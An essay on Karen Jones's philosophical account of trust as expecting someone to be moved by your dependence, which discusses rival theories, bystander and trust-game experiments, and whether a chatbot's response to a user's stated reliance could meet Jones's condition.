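# Being moved by another's dependence: Karen Jones's condition on trust, tested on language models

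## Trust, reliance and the expectation Karen Jones describes

Trust is an attitude that people take towards others on whom they depend. A patient trusts her surgeon, a tourist trusts the stranger who gives him directions, and a woman trusts her partner when she leaves her diary closed on a desk they share. Each of them could take precautions but doesn't. Moral philosophers wrote little about trust until Annette Baier noted their "strange silence" and began to address it in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). A large literature followed. Philosophers mostly agree that trusting someone exposes a person to betrayal and requires some optimism about the other's competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, they disagree about whether it also requires supposing anything about the other's motive for coming through.

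In her 1996 article *Trust as an Affective Attitude*, the philosopher Karen Jones gave one of the more demanding accounts of trust. On her view, trusting a friend with your house keys partly means expecting her to be moved by the thought that you are counting on her. Jones was writing mainly about relations between people, but people now also tell chatbots that they are counting on them, and a chatbot's reply can vary with what its user tells it. To judge whether that variation resembles what Jones described, we first need to distinguish trust from ordinary reliance.

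### Relying on something and trusting someone

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way, whatever makes it do so. People rely on chairs to hold and on the weather not to turn suddenly. A person who sits down is vulnerable to the chair, but many philosophers who work on trust don't call such reliance trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. People also rely on one another without trust. In Baier's example, somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there although they no longer trust anyone involved. They now rely on other people's fear of the new security guards.

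For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their good will towards you. Relying on their dependable habits is not enough, and neither is relying on their fear or anger, however regularly they show it, since they can act from either while wishing you harm. Motives that have nothing to do with you are not enough either. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper who guards his stock to protect his profits, but they trust him only so far as they also suppose that he wants them unharmed. Most real dealings involve both kinds of reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he believes the law would punish him otherwise. They may be able to predict his conduct very accurately, but many philosophers would still refuse to call him trustworthy.

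Immanuel Kant was so regular in his habits that, as the story goes, his neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. Baier uses this example to show how trust differs from reliance. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Faulkner (2017), drawing on the political theorist Russell Hardin, explains why in *The Problem of Trust*. To trust Kant to walk by at eight, his neighbours would have had to think that he had their interests at heart and took his walk at least partly because they depended on it. They rightly thought no such thing, so they only relied on him, however punctual he was.

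Philosophers often use the contrast between betrayal and disappointment to test whether someone trusted or merely relied. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but a friend who promised to wake her and didn't bother betrays her. The test does not explain why only the friend can betray her, and not everyone thinks the difference lies in motives. The philosopher Katherine Hawley thinks it lies in commitments. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on him. If he has let you understand that he will bring lunch for both of you, you can trust him to do it and feel betrayed when he forgets. On Hawley's view, the colleague's inner workings matter much less than what he has undertaken to do. Jones sides with Baier, who locates the difference in motives, and tightens Baier's account.

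### Jones's definition

For Jones, trust combines optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence with a confident expectation that she will, when it matters, be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her" (quoted in Hatherley, 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*). Competence matters because even a very kind dermatologist friend should not be trusted to take out a wisdom tooth. People usually trust someone to do a particular thing, or with a particular thing of value, so the competence need only cover that.

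In 1996, Jones understood goodwill broadly, as something that could be grounded in benevolence, conscientiousness or friendly feeling. This breadth lets her account cover strangers and professionals who have no special fondness for the person trusting them. But by 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she worried that goodwill so defined was a catchall, meaning only that some positive motive is present, perhaps one that isn't even directed at the truster. That worry makes the other half of her definition more important: the expectation that the person you trust will be moved by your counting on her. The rest of this report calls that requirement Jones's condition.

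Jones gave two arguments in 1996 for adding this condition to goodwill. The first is that people sometimes don't want your trust. A neighbour who finds that you have come to lean on her for childcare may object to your counting on her, rather than to your good opinion of her, so trust must involve more than thinking well of someone. The second is that you can expect a person to be reliably benevolent towards you and still not trust him, for instance because his idea of what is good for you differs from yours. Richard Holton, another philosopher of trust, gives a further reason to think goodwill is not enough, which is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. It is less clear that Jones's condition excludes the trickster, since a good one may depend on his victim's being moved by the thought that he, a stranded traveller with no wallet, is counting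 on her.

The optimism in Jones's definition is a feeling about the other person and need not amount to a belief. If you are optimistic that a neighbour will return your garden tools, you can trust him to do so without having formed the belief that he will. Because this optimism limits the conclusions a person draws, someone who trusts reads the other's conduct charitably and may miss what a suspicious observer would catch. This is one of the ways trust opens people to harm. Jones later allowed exceptions to her 1996 definition, which describes the typical case. Parents who lend the car to an unreliable teenager, hoping to make him more responsible, trust him in a way that rests more on what he ought to do than on confidence that he will do it.

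### Counting on

Jones explains the phrase "counting on" in a draft article, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. To count on something or someone is to build an expectation into your plans in a way that leaves you worse off if it proves false. Suppose two people expect the 8.10 train to run. One has the day off, and the other has a job interview at nine and has turned down a lift. Only the second is counting on the train, though she need not have thought about it consciously. Often, as here, the counting creates the dependence, because she would have taken the lift if she had thought the train doubtful. In other cases no lift is available, and a person has to count on the train despite grave doubts that it will run.

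Trains cannot respond to being counted on, so counting on something is not enough for trusting it. A person deciding what to do can take into account that someone else's plans rest on her decision, and the other person can build that into her plans. If the candidate in the interview example accepts the lift, she is counting on her friend, who would normally sleep until nine, to get up early, and to do it because the candidate has made no other arrangement. Jones's condition describes this second expectation, that your counting on someone will be part of what brings her to act. Jones later made the capacity to respond to another's dependence the core of her 2012 account of trustworthiness.

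### Whether a person can trust a chatbot, and whether the trust would fit

Whether a person can hold Jones's attitude towards a chatbot is a separate question from whether the chatbot can do what she expects of it. She may feel hopeful about its answer, read an odd sentence charitably, skip the second opinion, and feel betrayed if the answer turns out to be wrong. If she also expects the chatbot to be moved by her dependence on it, she has the whole attitude, whatever the chatbot is like.

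Whether trust fits the chatbot is a separate question. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains fit by comparison with the emotions. Fear fits what is dangerous, shame fits what is shameful, and trust fits what is trustworthy. An attitude of this kind is fitting when its object has the property the attitude represents it as having. A man terrified of a harmless garden spider is really afraid, but he is mistaken about the spider. In the same way, a user's trust in a chatbot could be sincere but unfitting, if nothing in the chatbot is moved by her counting on it.

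Jones writes in her 1996 article that machinery can be relied on, "but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Read literally, this makes trust in a mere machine impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes her to mean that only agents are fitting objects of trust. This reading is more plausible, since people plainly do have misdirected feelings. Jones required a will, but interpreted this generously enough to include firms and government bodies. On either reading, the words "or artificial" leave open whether some artefact might qualify. Some philosophers, including Hatherley, hold that AI systems have no motives and that trusting them is therefore a category error.

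Whether trust fits its object is also a separate question from whether it is justified. If you handed your wallet to a random passer-by who happened to be scrupulously honest, your trust would fit its object, but it would be unjustified if you had no evidence of her honesty and no other good reason to trust her. A chatbot's user may be in something like the reverse position. The chatbot's past answers could be good enough to justify her in relying on the next one, while her further expectation that the chatbot will be moved by her dependence is false.

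The comparison with fear also matters for testing, because trust and trustworthiness have to match. If trust includes the expectation Jones describes, trustworthiness must include the corresponding response. A high accuracy score therefore cannot show that a system deserves trust in her sense. That requires evidence of how the system responds to being counted on.

### How a user's words enter the answer

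A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. To produce an answer, it selects one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The model is first trained on an enormous quantity of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Its developers train it further on sample conversations and reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, which makes similar answers more probable. When a user writes to the chatbot, the computation starts from a text that contains her message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The probabilities of every fragment in the answer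 depend on that text, and this dependence is called conditioning. So if a user writes that she is relying on the answer, which this report calls stated reliance, the model conditions on those words, just as it conditions on her spelling and her choice of language.

### The visa letter

A woman drafts a letter to go with her visa renewal application. She pastes it into a chatbot, asks for a check, and adds that she is relying on it because she files tomorrow. The letter gives the expiry date of her current visa as 3 March in the opening paragraph and 3 May near the end. She is counting on the check in Jones's sense, because she plans to file without showing the letter to anyone else, and if the answer misses the mismatch she will be worse off than if she had asked a colleague that evening. She would be counting on it even if she hadn't said so, and saying so only adds that fact to the model's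 input.

The obvious experiment compares two versions of the woman's message. One version, *m*, is the letter with the request to check it. The other adds *r*, the sentence about relying on the answer. The model will almost never assign identical probabilities to the possible answers in both cases, because nearly any change to the input, perhaps even an extra comma, shifts them a little. Chatbots also usually select fragments of text partly at random, so two answers to the same message can differ. A difference between one pair of answers therefore shows almost nothing, and even a stable difference over hundreds of pairs may not be the one Jones's condition requires. The condition has four parts, and a system could fail any of them. All four are separate from competence, since a system might respond to the woman's dependence in just the right way and still misread a date.

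The system has to recognise that she is counting on it, not just react to the word "relying". She would be counting on it just as much if she had written instead that she files in the morning and that nobody else will see the letter. The letter might also mention that her employer relies on her, but that has no bearing on how much depends on the check.

For a system to be moved by a person's dependence, that dependence has to make a difference to what the system does. Comparing its answers to two messages, one of which includes a sentence about the dependence, is a useful test but can mislead. A conscientious human proofreader who reads every letter twice would find the wrong date with or without that sentence, and it would be strange to conclude that she is unmoved by people's dependence on her. An unchanged answer counts most clearly against a system when it checks carelessly without the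 sentence.

For Jones, the thought that the user is counting on the system must move it directly. A human assistant who rechecks the dates because he wants a good review is responding to the review. His motive falls under Baier's list of insufficient motives, since his care would end if the incentive were removed. Language models raise a similar doubt because post-training rewarded answers that raters preferred. A model's extra care for a user with a deadline might be a by-product of whatever pleased the raters.

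*Being moved favourably.* Faulkner observes that an opportunist also acts in response to another person's dependence. A mechanic may inflate his quote because he guesses that a customer won't get a second one. A chatbot would do something similar if it responded to the woman's deadline by pushing a paid express review. A warm reply that wishes her luck for tomorrow but leaves both dates in the letter is a less sinister failure.

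## How being counted on can work as a reason

Jones developed her account of trustworthiness in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the draft of an article she published in 2012. Philosophers had been testing definitions of trust against their intuitions about particular cases, but their intuitions differed. If you depend on a person's fear of you, for example, some would say that you trust her and others that you merely rely on her. Jones doubts that more cases will settle such disputes, so she asks what people need the words "trust" and "trustworthy" for when they already have "reliance" and "reliable", which apply equally well to people, animals and bridges.

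### What the concept is for

Jones starts from the fact that human beings are finite, social and reflective. None of us can do everything we need to do alone, so we depend on other people, who can help or harm us. We depend on rivers too, and we build embankments against floods, but a river cannot anticipate what we will do, while an animal can. A dog that sees another dog signal an attack, or an invitation to play, adjusts its behaviour. Human beings also have some grasp of what other people believe and expect, so they can take into account that someone else's plans depend on what they do.

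People know that being counted on can move others to act, so they can count on that response, as the job candidate does when she accepts her friend's lift. A person may respond to being counted on in this way even when the other's plans alone would not have moved her. Jones thinks we need the concepts of trust and trustworthiness for cases like this, where one person counts on another to respond to being counted on.

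People often anticipate each other's choices without expecting anyone to be moved by their dependence. Share traders, for example, guess what other traders expect and buy or sell accordingly. Each knows that the others' choices affect him, but none expects the others to hold on to their shares just because he needs the price to stay up.

According to Jones, we single out the special response to dependence in order to encourage it. Adults teach children to be trustworthy by pointing out that someone is counting on them, and showing trust in a person sometimes makes them trustworthy. The concept therefore helps to produce what it describes, an idea Jones borrows from the philosopher Ian Hacking. She compares it to words such as "masculine" and "feminine". Some generalisations about men and women hold partly because people accept these words and adjust their behaviour to the norms that come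 with them.

The argument shows that a word for this response would be useful, but not that "trustworthy" is already that word. Jones grants that an argument from a concept's purpose could end in replacing the concept we have. She replies that in this case the result fits and explains what other philosophers have said about trustworthiness. The argument also doesn't prove that being counted on is a good reason to do anything, only that we have a strong interest in there being people who treat it as one. Jones thinks that whether it is a reason depends on who is counting on whom, and for what.

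Jones also uses the argument against accounts that treat trust as an assessment of risk. For the social scientist Diego Gambetta, trusting someone means judging it sufficiently probable that he will do something that benefits you, or at least doesn't harm you. A trustworthy person is then anyone likely enough to do it, whether out of fear, vanity, habit or kindness. Jones objects that this leaves out the person doing the trusting and describes only a relation between someone and an act. People who would return a borrowed ladder for any reason at all have nothing else in common, so nobody could work out a general way to produce more of them. The objection is a little hasty, because someone who hires out ladders would find it useful to know who returns them, but we can already call those people "reliable".

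### Taking something as a reason

For Jones, a person takes a consideration as a reason when she gives it a justifying role in her deliberation. If she has promised to water a neighbour's plants, the promise counts in favour of going round. It may also change how much other considerations matter, so that rain, normally a good excuse for staying in, counts for little.

The claim that being counted on can work as a reason is about psychology, and it leaves open whether being counted on really is a reason. People often mistake bad reasons for good ones, and they can even treat something as a reason while judging that it isn't one. Jones cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who admits that he does this more often than he would like. For example, a man may have decided that his late aunt's dislike of green wallpaper is irrelevant and still find himself treating it as a reason not to choose green.

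Usually something in the background explains why a consideration has this role for one person and not for another. Jones calls this a background reason-enabling condition, or enabling condition. When it is present, a person tends to notice the consideration and treat it as a reason, though she may still miss it if she is tired or rushed, or deliberately set it aside. Character traits, passing emotions, values and agreements can all be enabling conditions. Jones adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a college admissions committee agrees to count an applicant's family ties to the college in her favour. One member goes along because such ties bring in donations. Another thinks the college owes it to its former students, and a third only wants the committee to be able to deliberate from shared premises. All three now treat the family tie as a reason.

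Background conditions can also prevent a fact from working as a reason. If an official handing out famine relief sees his daughter in the queue, he must give no weight to the fact that she is his daughter, although at home it would settle many questions.

Jones argues that the reason a person gives can be their real reason even if it moves them only because of some enabling condition. Her example is a compassionate man who stops to help a stranger. Without his compassion he would have walked past, but his reason for stopping was that the stranger needed help. His compassion explains why that need moved him. If his reason had been "I am compassionate", he would have been acting partly out of concern for his own character. In the same way, a friend who drives you to hospital at night does so because you need to get there, and the friendship explains why your need is enough to get her out of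 bed.

### Basic trustworthiness

Jones defines basic trustworthiness as a relation between two people and a domain. *B* is trustworthy with respect to *A* in a domain *D* if and only if *B* is competent in *D* and, if *A* were to count on her there, *B* would take *A*'s counting on her as a compelling reason to do what *A* is counting on her to do.

The words "were *A* to" in Jones's condition make trustworthiness a disposition. A woman can be trustworthy about looking after children even if no parent has ever asked her to. But to have the right disposition, she has to be able to tell when someone is counting on her and roughly for what. Basic trustworthiness doesn't require her to let people know that she has it, though what Jones calls rich trustworthiness does.

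A compelling reason, for Jones, is hard to outweigh but need not override every other reason. Suppose a woman has agreed to collect a friend's son from school. On the way she comes across a road accident and is the only person there to help, so she stops and the boy waits an hour. She had a weightier reason, so her friend has no ground for thinking less of her. A burst tyre would also excuse her, since it would cast no doubt on her driving. But if she was late because she stopped to look at shoes, she didn't give the boy's waiting enough weight. Jones accepts that the line is vague. People can disagree about whether someone took a reason as compelling, and an untrustworthy person can always claim that something more pressing came up.

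Jones thinks most people give too little weight to being counted on. Sympathy makes nearly everyone somewhat responsive to other people's dependence, so they are what she calls "almost trustworthy" in many domains, and would come through if they didn't have to give up other things they care about. This suggests removing the competing considerations. A firm that pays its proofreaders by the letter gives them a reason to skim, and the same proofreaders may become trustworthy if it pays them by the hour. Institutions can also foster conscientiousness in the people who work for them, which strengthens their response to dependence.

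Several people can count on the same person for incompatible things, which is awkward if someone's dependence is the central reason to act. Jones's example is a spy in the command of a genocidal regime. The regime counts on him to advance its cause and the liberation army counts on him to stop it, so he can be trustworthy to one only by being untrustworthy to the other. Jones concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Justice may require a person to lie, but it makes no sense to say that honesty does, whereas trustworthiness can require her to let down someone who is counting on her. Trustworthiness also depends on competence in a way that honesty doesn't. Someone who can't repair a roof is no worse a person for it, but it would be a mistake to trust her to repair one.

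### Removing the other incentive

Jones's 1996 definition required the trusted person to be *directly* moved, and the 2012 account gives a way to tell whether she is. A young cook who is afraid of a violent-tempered head chef, for example, might keep careful track of the chef's expectations and meet them more punctually than a friend would. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, such a person is really tracking the prospect of retaliation, and the other's expectations are only a marker for it. If the cook knew that the chef could not punish him one evening, he would still be afraid of the man, but the chef's depending on him for the sauce would no longer make any difference to what he did.

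Jones's test keeps the background state, such as fear, as it was and removes only the incentive that the state makes a person look out for. The state has to stay because removing it would remove the enabling condition itself. If a friendship ends, for example, the former friends may stop caring whether they let each other down, but nobody would infer that each had been after something else all along. Friendship passes the test, because a friend will care that you are waiting at the station even if nobody would ever reward her for coming or find out that she hadn't. Fear fails, and Jones says that anger and hatred do too. Indifference fails more simply, since it seems to stop a person from taking the other's dependence as a reason at all. Some cases are mixed, such as a son who tries to live up to the expectations of a stern father whom he both fears and reveres.

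Self-interest is harder to rule out, because it can make a person attend closely to what others need from him. Hardin built his account of trust on this kind of self-interest. His *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, defines trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests into account. A plumber who hopes for more work from a landlady has such an interest in fixing her boiler properly. Jones adds that the plumber need not care about all her interests. He has reason to look after the ones she is counting on him for, and meddling in the others might lose him the customer. To an observer, his behaviour would look very much like responding to her dependence.

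Jones answers with Hardin's own example, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer have an arrangement to use army funds for private gain. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that the arrangement existed. The officer still counts on him and has more at stake than before. Only Trifonov's prospect of further profit has gone. Jones concludes that the officer's dependence was never his reason for repaying and had only indicated where Trifonov's advantage lay.

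A defender of Hardin could object that the example is unfair. Trifonov's interest in the relationship ended with the posting, much as a friendship might, so the case removes the enabling condition as well as the incentive. Suppose instead that the posting continues, and one month Trifonov can keep part of the money without the officer ever noticing. He values the relationship as much as before, and keeping the money would not damage it. If only self-interest moves him, he will keep the money. Hardin's defender may reply that people can rarely be certain of escaping notice, so in a long relationship the self-interested partner will mostly behave like the responsive one. This is probably true, and it explains why self-interest is often good enough to rely on, but the self-interested partner is still not acting because the other person depends on him.

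Philip Pettit argues in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) that the desire for esteem can move people to respond to trust. Someone who trusts you shows that she thinks well of you, which gives you a motive to live up to her opinion. Jones objects that what wins esteem can easily differ from what people are counting on you to do. If a choir is counting on a volunteer to put out chairs before a concert, but she cares mainly about what people think of her, she may spend the time on the flowers because the audience will notice them. Jones also cites the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who argues that the desire for esteem is a manipulative and unstable basis for responding to trust.

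Jones does not dismiss esteem altogether. We tend to like people who seem to like us, and liking them makes us amiable towards them. Amiability is an enabling condition, so a person who feels it will take "she's counting on me" as a reason. On this view, the pleasure of being well thought of works indirectly, by making a person friendlier, and the effect quickly fades if she begins to think that others are exploiting her.

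### How much goodwill it takes

The test helps sort the many motives that philosophers have connected with trust. Baier excluded fear and anger. In 1996 Jones allowed friendliness, benevolence and conscientiousness, but she later worried that the word "goodwill" was covering too much. She now thinks that each admissible motive explains, in some contexts, why a person would take another's dependence as a reason, and that the excluded motives never do. A good friend takes it as a reason because she is a good friend, and a conscientious doctor does so because she is a conscientious doctor, at least for her own patients.

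A trustworthy person takes the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. A deeper motive may explain why she does, but it need not be the same for everyone, and there may be none. If motives can vary like this, a theory of trustworthiness can leave them out and include only the response to being counted on.

For Jones, this also explains why so many people think that the trustworthy must have goodwill. They are right in a minimal sense, because responding to someone's dependence already shows her a measure of goodwill. Their mistake is to look for a further kindly feeling behind the response. Jones gives the example of a morning when she is snarling at the whole world but still comes through, unsmiling, for some of the people counting on her. On this account, whoever checks the woman's visa letter doesn't need to be fond of her. A chatbot would not fail Jones's condition merely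 because it lacked friendly feelings, but it would still need something that amounts to treating the woman's dependence as a justification for what it does.

Jones thinks the bare fact that someone is counting on you can sometimes be reason enough to help them, though not with ends you actively oppose. This makes her fairly hopeful about life in large cities, where people move often, deal mostly with strangers and disagree about values. If trustworthiness needed long relationships, as Hardin's account suggests, or shared values, it would be scarce there, and people would do better to design institutions that made it unnecessary.

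### People who would have acted anyway

Many people we would call trustworthy seem to do the right thing without thinking about who depends on them. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, uses such people to argue that trust does not require the expectation Jones describes. He is responding directly to Faulkner, who holds that someone who trusts a speaker expects her to know of his reliance and to be moved by it. In one of Nickel's examples, Professor Zorn writes long, helpful comments on her students' essays, though everyone knows that almost no students read the comments. Her student Sam believes that professors ought to write such comments and has heard that she does. He knows she has little reason to think he will read hers, but if his essay came back without any, he would resent it and drop her class. Nickel thinks that Sam trusts Zorn, and that it would be irrational for Sam to suppose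 that she writes because he is relying on her.

Nickel's second case concerns hotel owners on a travel website that has become notorious for false advertising. A few still post accurate information, though they know hardly anyone will believe it. Chung has heard from friends that one of these owners is honest, and he books a room based on her posts. He would feel wronged if it cost more than the advertised 68 euros. Nickel makes the same point about traffic. We trust strangers to stop at a red light because we expect them to respect the rules, whether or not they are thinking of us. On his alternative account, the person who trusts ascribes an obligation to the other and expects her to take it seriously, which is enough to explain the resentment if she doesn't.

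The conditional form of Jones's definition partly answers these cases. Zorn can be trustworthy with respect to Sam without knowing that he is counting on her, as long as she *would* take it as a reason if she knew. But Nickel's objection is about what Sam expects, and Jones still holds that people who trust someone expect her to be moved by the thought that they are counting on her.

Jones might loosen that expectation. Nickel uses a strong version, in which the trusted person must believe that this particular person is relying on her. He needs it because Faulkner's argument is about testimony, and has to explain why someone who is told a thing has more reason to believe it than an eavesdropper does. Jones doesn't need to explain that difference. She could allow that Zorn writes for whichever student reads the comments, that the hotel owner posts for the few who will believe her, and that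 a driver stops for whoever may be on the crossing. All of them would then be moved by someone's dependence without knowing whose it is. Jones would have to change her definition, though, because it names a particular person *A*.

Even this would not cover a Zorn who would keep writing if she were certain nobody would ever read it. Sam's confidence would then rest entirely on Zorn's sense of duty, and Jones would have to say that he relies on it without trusting her. Many people will find that counterintuitive. Nickel takes Sam's readiness to feel resentment as a sign of trust, but he also observes that you may resent a neighbour for stealing your bicycle although you never trusted him. Resentment can therefore be a response to a wrong without any betrayal of trust. Sam does rely on Zorn, though, whereas you did not rely on the neighbour, so the comparison weakens Nickel's case without defeating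 it.

A related difficulty is that a conscientious person's routine can hide her responsiveness to others' dependence. Suppose that two human assistants in an office read every letter twice, and would have read the visa letter twice whether or not its author had mentioned that she was filing the next day. One does it because the office manual says so. The other started after a client's application was refused over a wrong date. If the manual is revised to require a single reading, the first assistant stops at one. The second still reads the visa letter again if she learns that the woman is filing tomorrow and that nobody else will see it, because she was responsive to clients' dependence all along.

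Jones writes that much trustworthy behaviour becomes routine, and that people need to think about who is counting on them only when some temptation threatens the routine. Even then, they need not think the words "she is counting on me." They may think of it as not letting someone down, or as following through, and given the right background even "it's what I always do" can express the same reason. Baier had excluded dependable habits from the motives that trust relies on, but Jones replies that there are habits of trustworthiness too.

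Jones's best illustration is Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. In a note to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she suggests that he was probably already trustworthy about the time, because he was an obliging man and would have taken his neighbours' dependence as a reason had he known of it. But he didn't know, so his walk did not yet express his trustworthiness. If he finds out, he may still walk at the same hour, but his regularity can now come to express his trustworthiness because he takes his neighbours' dependence into account. On a wet afternoon when he would rather stay at home, he has a reason to go out that he did not have before.

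At this stage the neighbours may still only be relying on Kant. *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer 2024) cites Jones's 2012 article on whether a trustworthy person's motive must come from realising that someone trusts her. The Kant example suggests that, for Jones, it need not, because Kant can respond to his neighbours' counting on him before any of them expects him to.

Jones then supposes that it becomes common knowledge among the neighbours that Kant is aware of their reliance. Now they can count on him to respond to it, which is the expectation that she calls trust. She suspects that dependence of this layered kind is one source of the authority that conventions have over people. It would also change what the neighbours could say to him if he slept in one day. Before, they could only have been disappointed. Now they could reproach him in the words that Jones (2017)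 took as the title of a later chapter, *‘But I Was Counting On You!’*

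## Evidence that people are moved by being depended on

A student in a café asks a stranger at the next table to watch her laptop while she takes a phone call outside, and offers him nothing in return. If he agrees, he will probably stay until she comes back, even if he had meant to leave. Jones would say he takes her counting on him as a reason to stay. Pettit would point out that her request shows a good opinion of him, which he would like to live up to.

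Both explanations assume that strangers do respond to such requests. Psychologists have tested this by staging thefts, and economists by paying people to choose between keeping money and sharing it with someone who hoped they would share. The results also give a standard for judging language models, since a lapse that is common among people is hardly evidence that a model falls short of them.

### Guarding a stranger's belongings

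In the summer of 1972, the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts at Jones Beach in New York. A member of his team put down a towel and a radio near other people, stayed for several minutes and walked away. Another member then took the radio. According to a student newspaper article (Posner, 2020), onlookers intervened in only 4 of 20 trials, but in 19 of 20 when the radio's owner had first asked people nearby to watch it. ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009) gives the same rates. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with only 20 trials per condition. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) describes a similar effect when the thief took a suitcase in a New York cafeteria.

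Confronting a thief is awkward and may be dangerous, so the people who did it must have given the request considerable weight. Moriarty thought that bystanders often do nothing because they feel conflicting pressures, and that agreeing in advance simplifies the decision. This resembles Jones's remark that a promise can make other considerations count for less. The man in the café would normally have good reasons to stay out of a quarrel between strangers, but most of them look like excuses once he has agreed to watch the laptop.

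But the person asked to watch the radio on the beach learned whose it was, as well as that the owner was counting on him. Without knowing that, he might have taken the thief for a friend of the owner. In 2009 ABC News restaged the thefts for a hidden-camera programme. One man who did nothing said he had thought of calling the lifeguard but then wondered whether he was making a fuss about nothing. Another man, who had exchanged a few words with the victim beforehand, followed the thief for more than 200 yards. Producers choose their clips, so neither man is strong evidence of how people generally behave. Still, the first man's hesitation suggests that a request may work partly by removing doubt about whether a theft is happening.

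A request also directs attention. Moriarty found that people who had agreed to watch a stranger's belongings were more likely to notice the theft. Among people who noticed it, those who had agreed were also more likely to stop it. Only the second finding is about how much weight people give to another's dependence, but the first matters too, because someone who cares about a stranger's radio can't save it if she doesn't notice the theft.

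The neighbours on the beach had also given their word. In a pretest for *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) found that bystanders did not intervene unless they had made a verbal commitment beforehand. This fits Hawley's view that trust is about commitments. But bystanders also intervened more often when the victim stood to lose more. The size of the loss made less difference to women, many of whom helped even when little was at stake. Someone who cared only about keeping his word would guard a cheap umbrella as faithfully as an expensive camera, so the commitment doesn't fully explain the bystanders' behaviour. They may also have been responding to how much the other person had at stake, or they may think it worse to steal something expensive.

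### A formula for letting someone down

Economists have tried to make the motive precise enough to test. In the theory they call guilt aversion, a person dislikes giving others less than he thinks they expect. Suppose that *B* decides how much money he and *A* will each receive. His satisfaction with the outcome is

U_B = m_B − θ · max(0, e − m_A)

Here m_B is the money *B* receives, m_A is the money *A* receives, and e is the amount *B* thinks *A* expects. The number θ measures how much it bothers *B* when *A* gets less than e. The term beginning with "max" is *A*'s shortfall, or zero if she gets at least e, so *B* gains nothing by exceeding her expectations.

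Suppose *B* can keep 10 and leave *A* nothing, or keep 4 and give her 6, and he thinks she expects 5. If he keeps the money, she is 5 short, and his satisfaction is 10 − 5θ. If he shares, she gets more than she expected, so he feels no guilt and his satisfaction is 4. Sharing is therefore better for him only if θ is greater than 1.2. A purely selfish person, with a θ of zero, always keeps the money.

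The threshold depends on what *B* thinks *A* expects. If he thinks she expects 2, he shares only if θ exceeds 3. If he thinks she expects nothing, he won't share, however sensitive he is to guilt. Raising the expectation above 6 doesn't lower the threshold further. If he thinks she expects 8, for example, he expects to disappoint her by 8 if he keeps the money and by 2 if he shares it. The difference is still 6, so the threshold stays at 1.

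### Promises in a trust game

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested guilt aversion with anonymously paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the basic version of the game, *A* could stay out, which gave both players 5 dollars, or go in and let *B* choose. *B* could then take 14 dollars and leave *A* with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die that gave *A* 12 dollars unless it came up one. Rolling cost *B* 4 dollars and gave *A* an average of 10.

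If *A* goes in, she gives up a certain 5 dollars and will be worse off if *B* keeps the money, so she is counting on him in Jones's sense. If she ends up with nothing, she never learns whether he kept the money or rolled the die and it came up badly, so he need not fear her reproaches. If he is selfish he will not roll, and an *A* who foresees this will stay out, so both get 5 dollars when they could have averaged 10.

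Guilt can change this. Charness and Dufwenberg write τ for *B*'s estimate of how likely *A* thinks he is to roll. Since a roll is worth 10 dollars to her on average, he thinks she expects 10τ dollars. If γ is his sensitivity to guilt, he will roll when 14 − 10γτ is less than 10, which means γτ exceeds 0.4. He needs a γ above 0.5 if he thinks she is 80% confident that he will roll, and above 1 if he thinks she is only 40% confident. A promise to roll can therefore be self-fulfilling. It raises her confidence, and because he knows this, he would feel worse about letting her down.

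In some sessions each *B* could write *A* any message he liked before she chose. After everyone had chosen, the experimenters asked each *A* to guess what proportion of the *B*s had rolled, and each *B* to guess the average guess of the *A*s who had gone in. They paid 5 dollars for a guess within five percentage points. The *B*s who thought that *A*s expected them to roll did so more often, with or without messages, and promises to roll greatly increased cooperation. Charness and Dufwenberg took these results as support for guilt aversion.

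They acknowledged that their results have another explanation. A generous person may assume that most people are generous and expect generosity from others, so her belief about what *A* expects may come from her own generosity. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, although the inference can be reasonable, since your own inclinations are some evidence about other people's. If the effect is at work, the people who roll will report high expectations even if those expectations didn't affect their decision. Promises raise a similar problem, because a person who has promised may roll to keep her word. In this experiment the promise and the expectation came together, so nobody could tell which mattered.

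### Separating the promise from the expectation

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate them. He had 192 students in Jena play a simplified version of the game over eight rounds, with a new partner each round. Two students first exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of the two, whom economists call the dictator, to either keep 14 euros or roll. The amounts were the same as before, but the other student, the recipient, had no decision to make.

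Before the dictators chose, Vanberg switched half of the recipients to a different dictator. He told the dictators about the switch but didn't tell the recipients. A dictator with a new recipient could read that recipient's earlier messages and see whether somebody else had promised to roll. The recipient expected as much as if there had been no switch, and the dictator knew this. If people roll to avoid disappointing expectations, somebody else's promise should move a dictator as much as her own.

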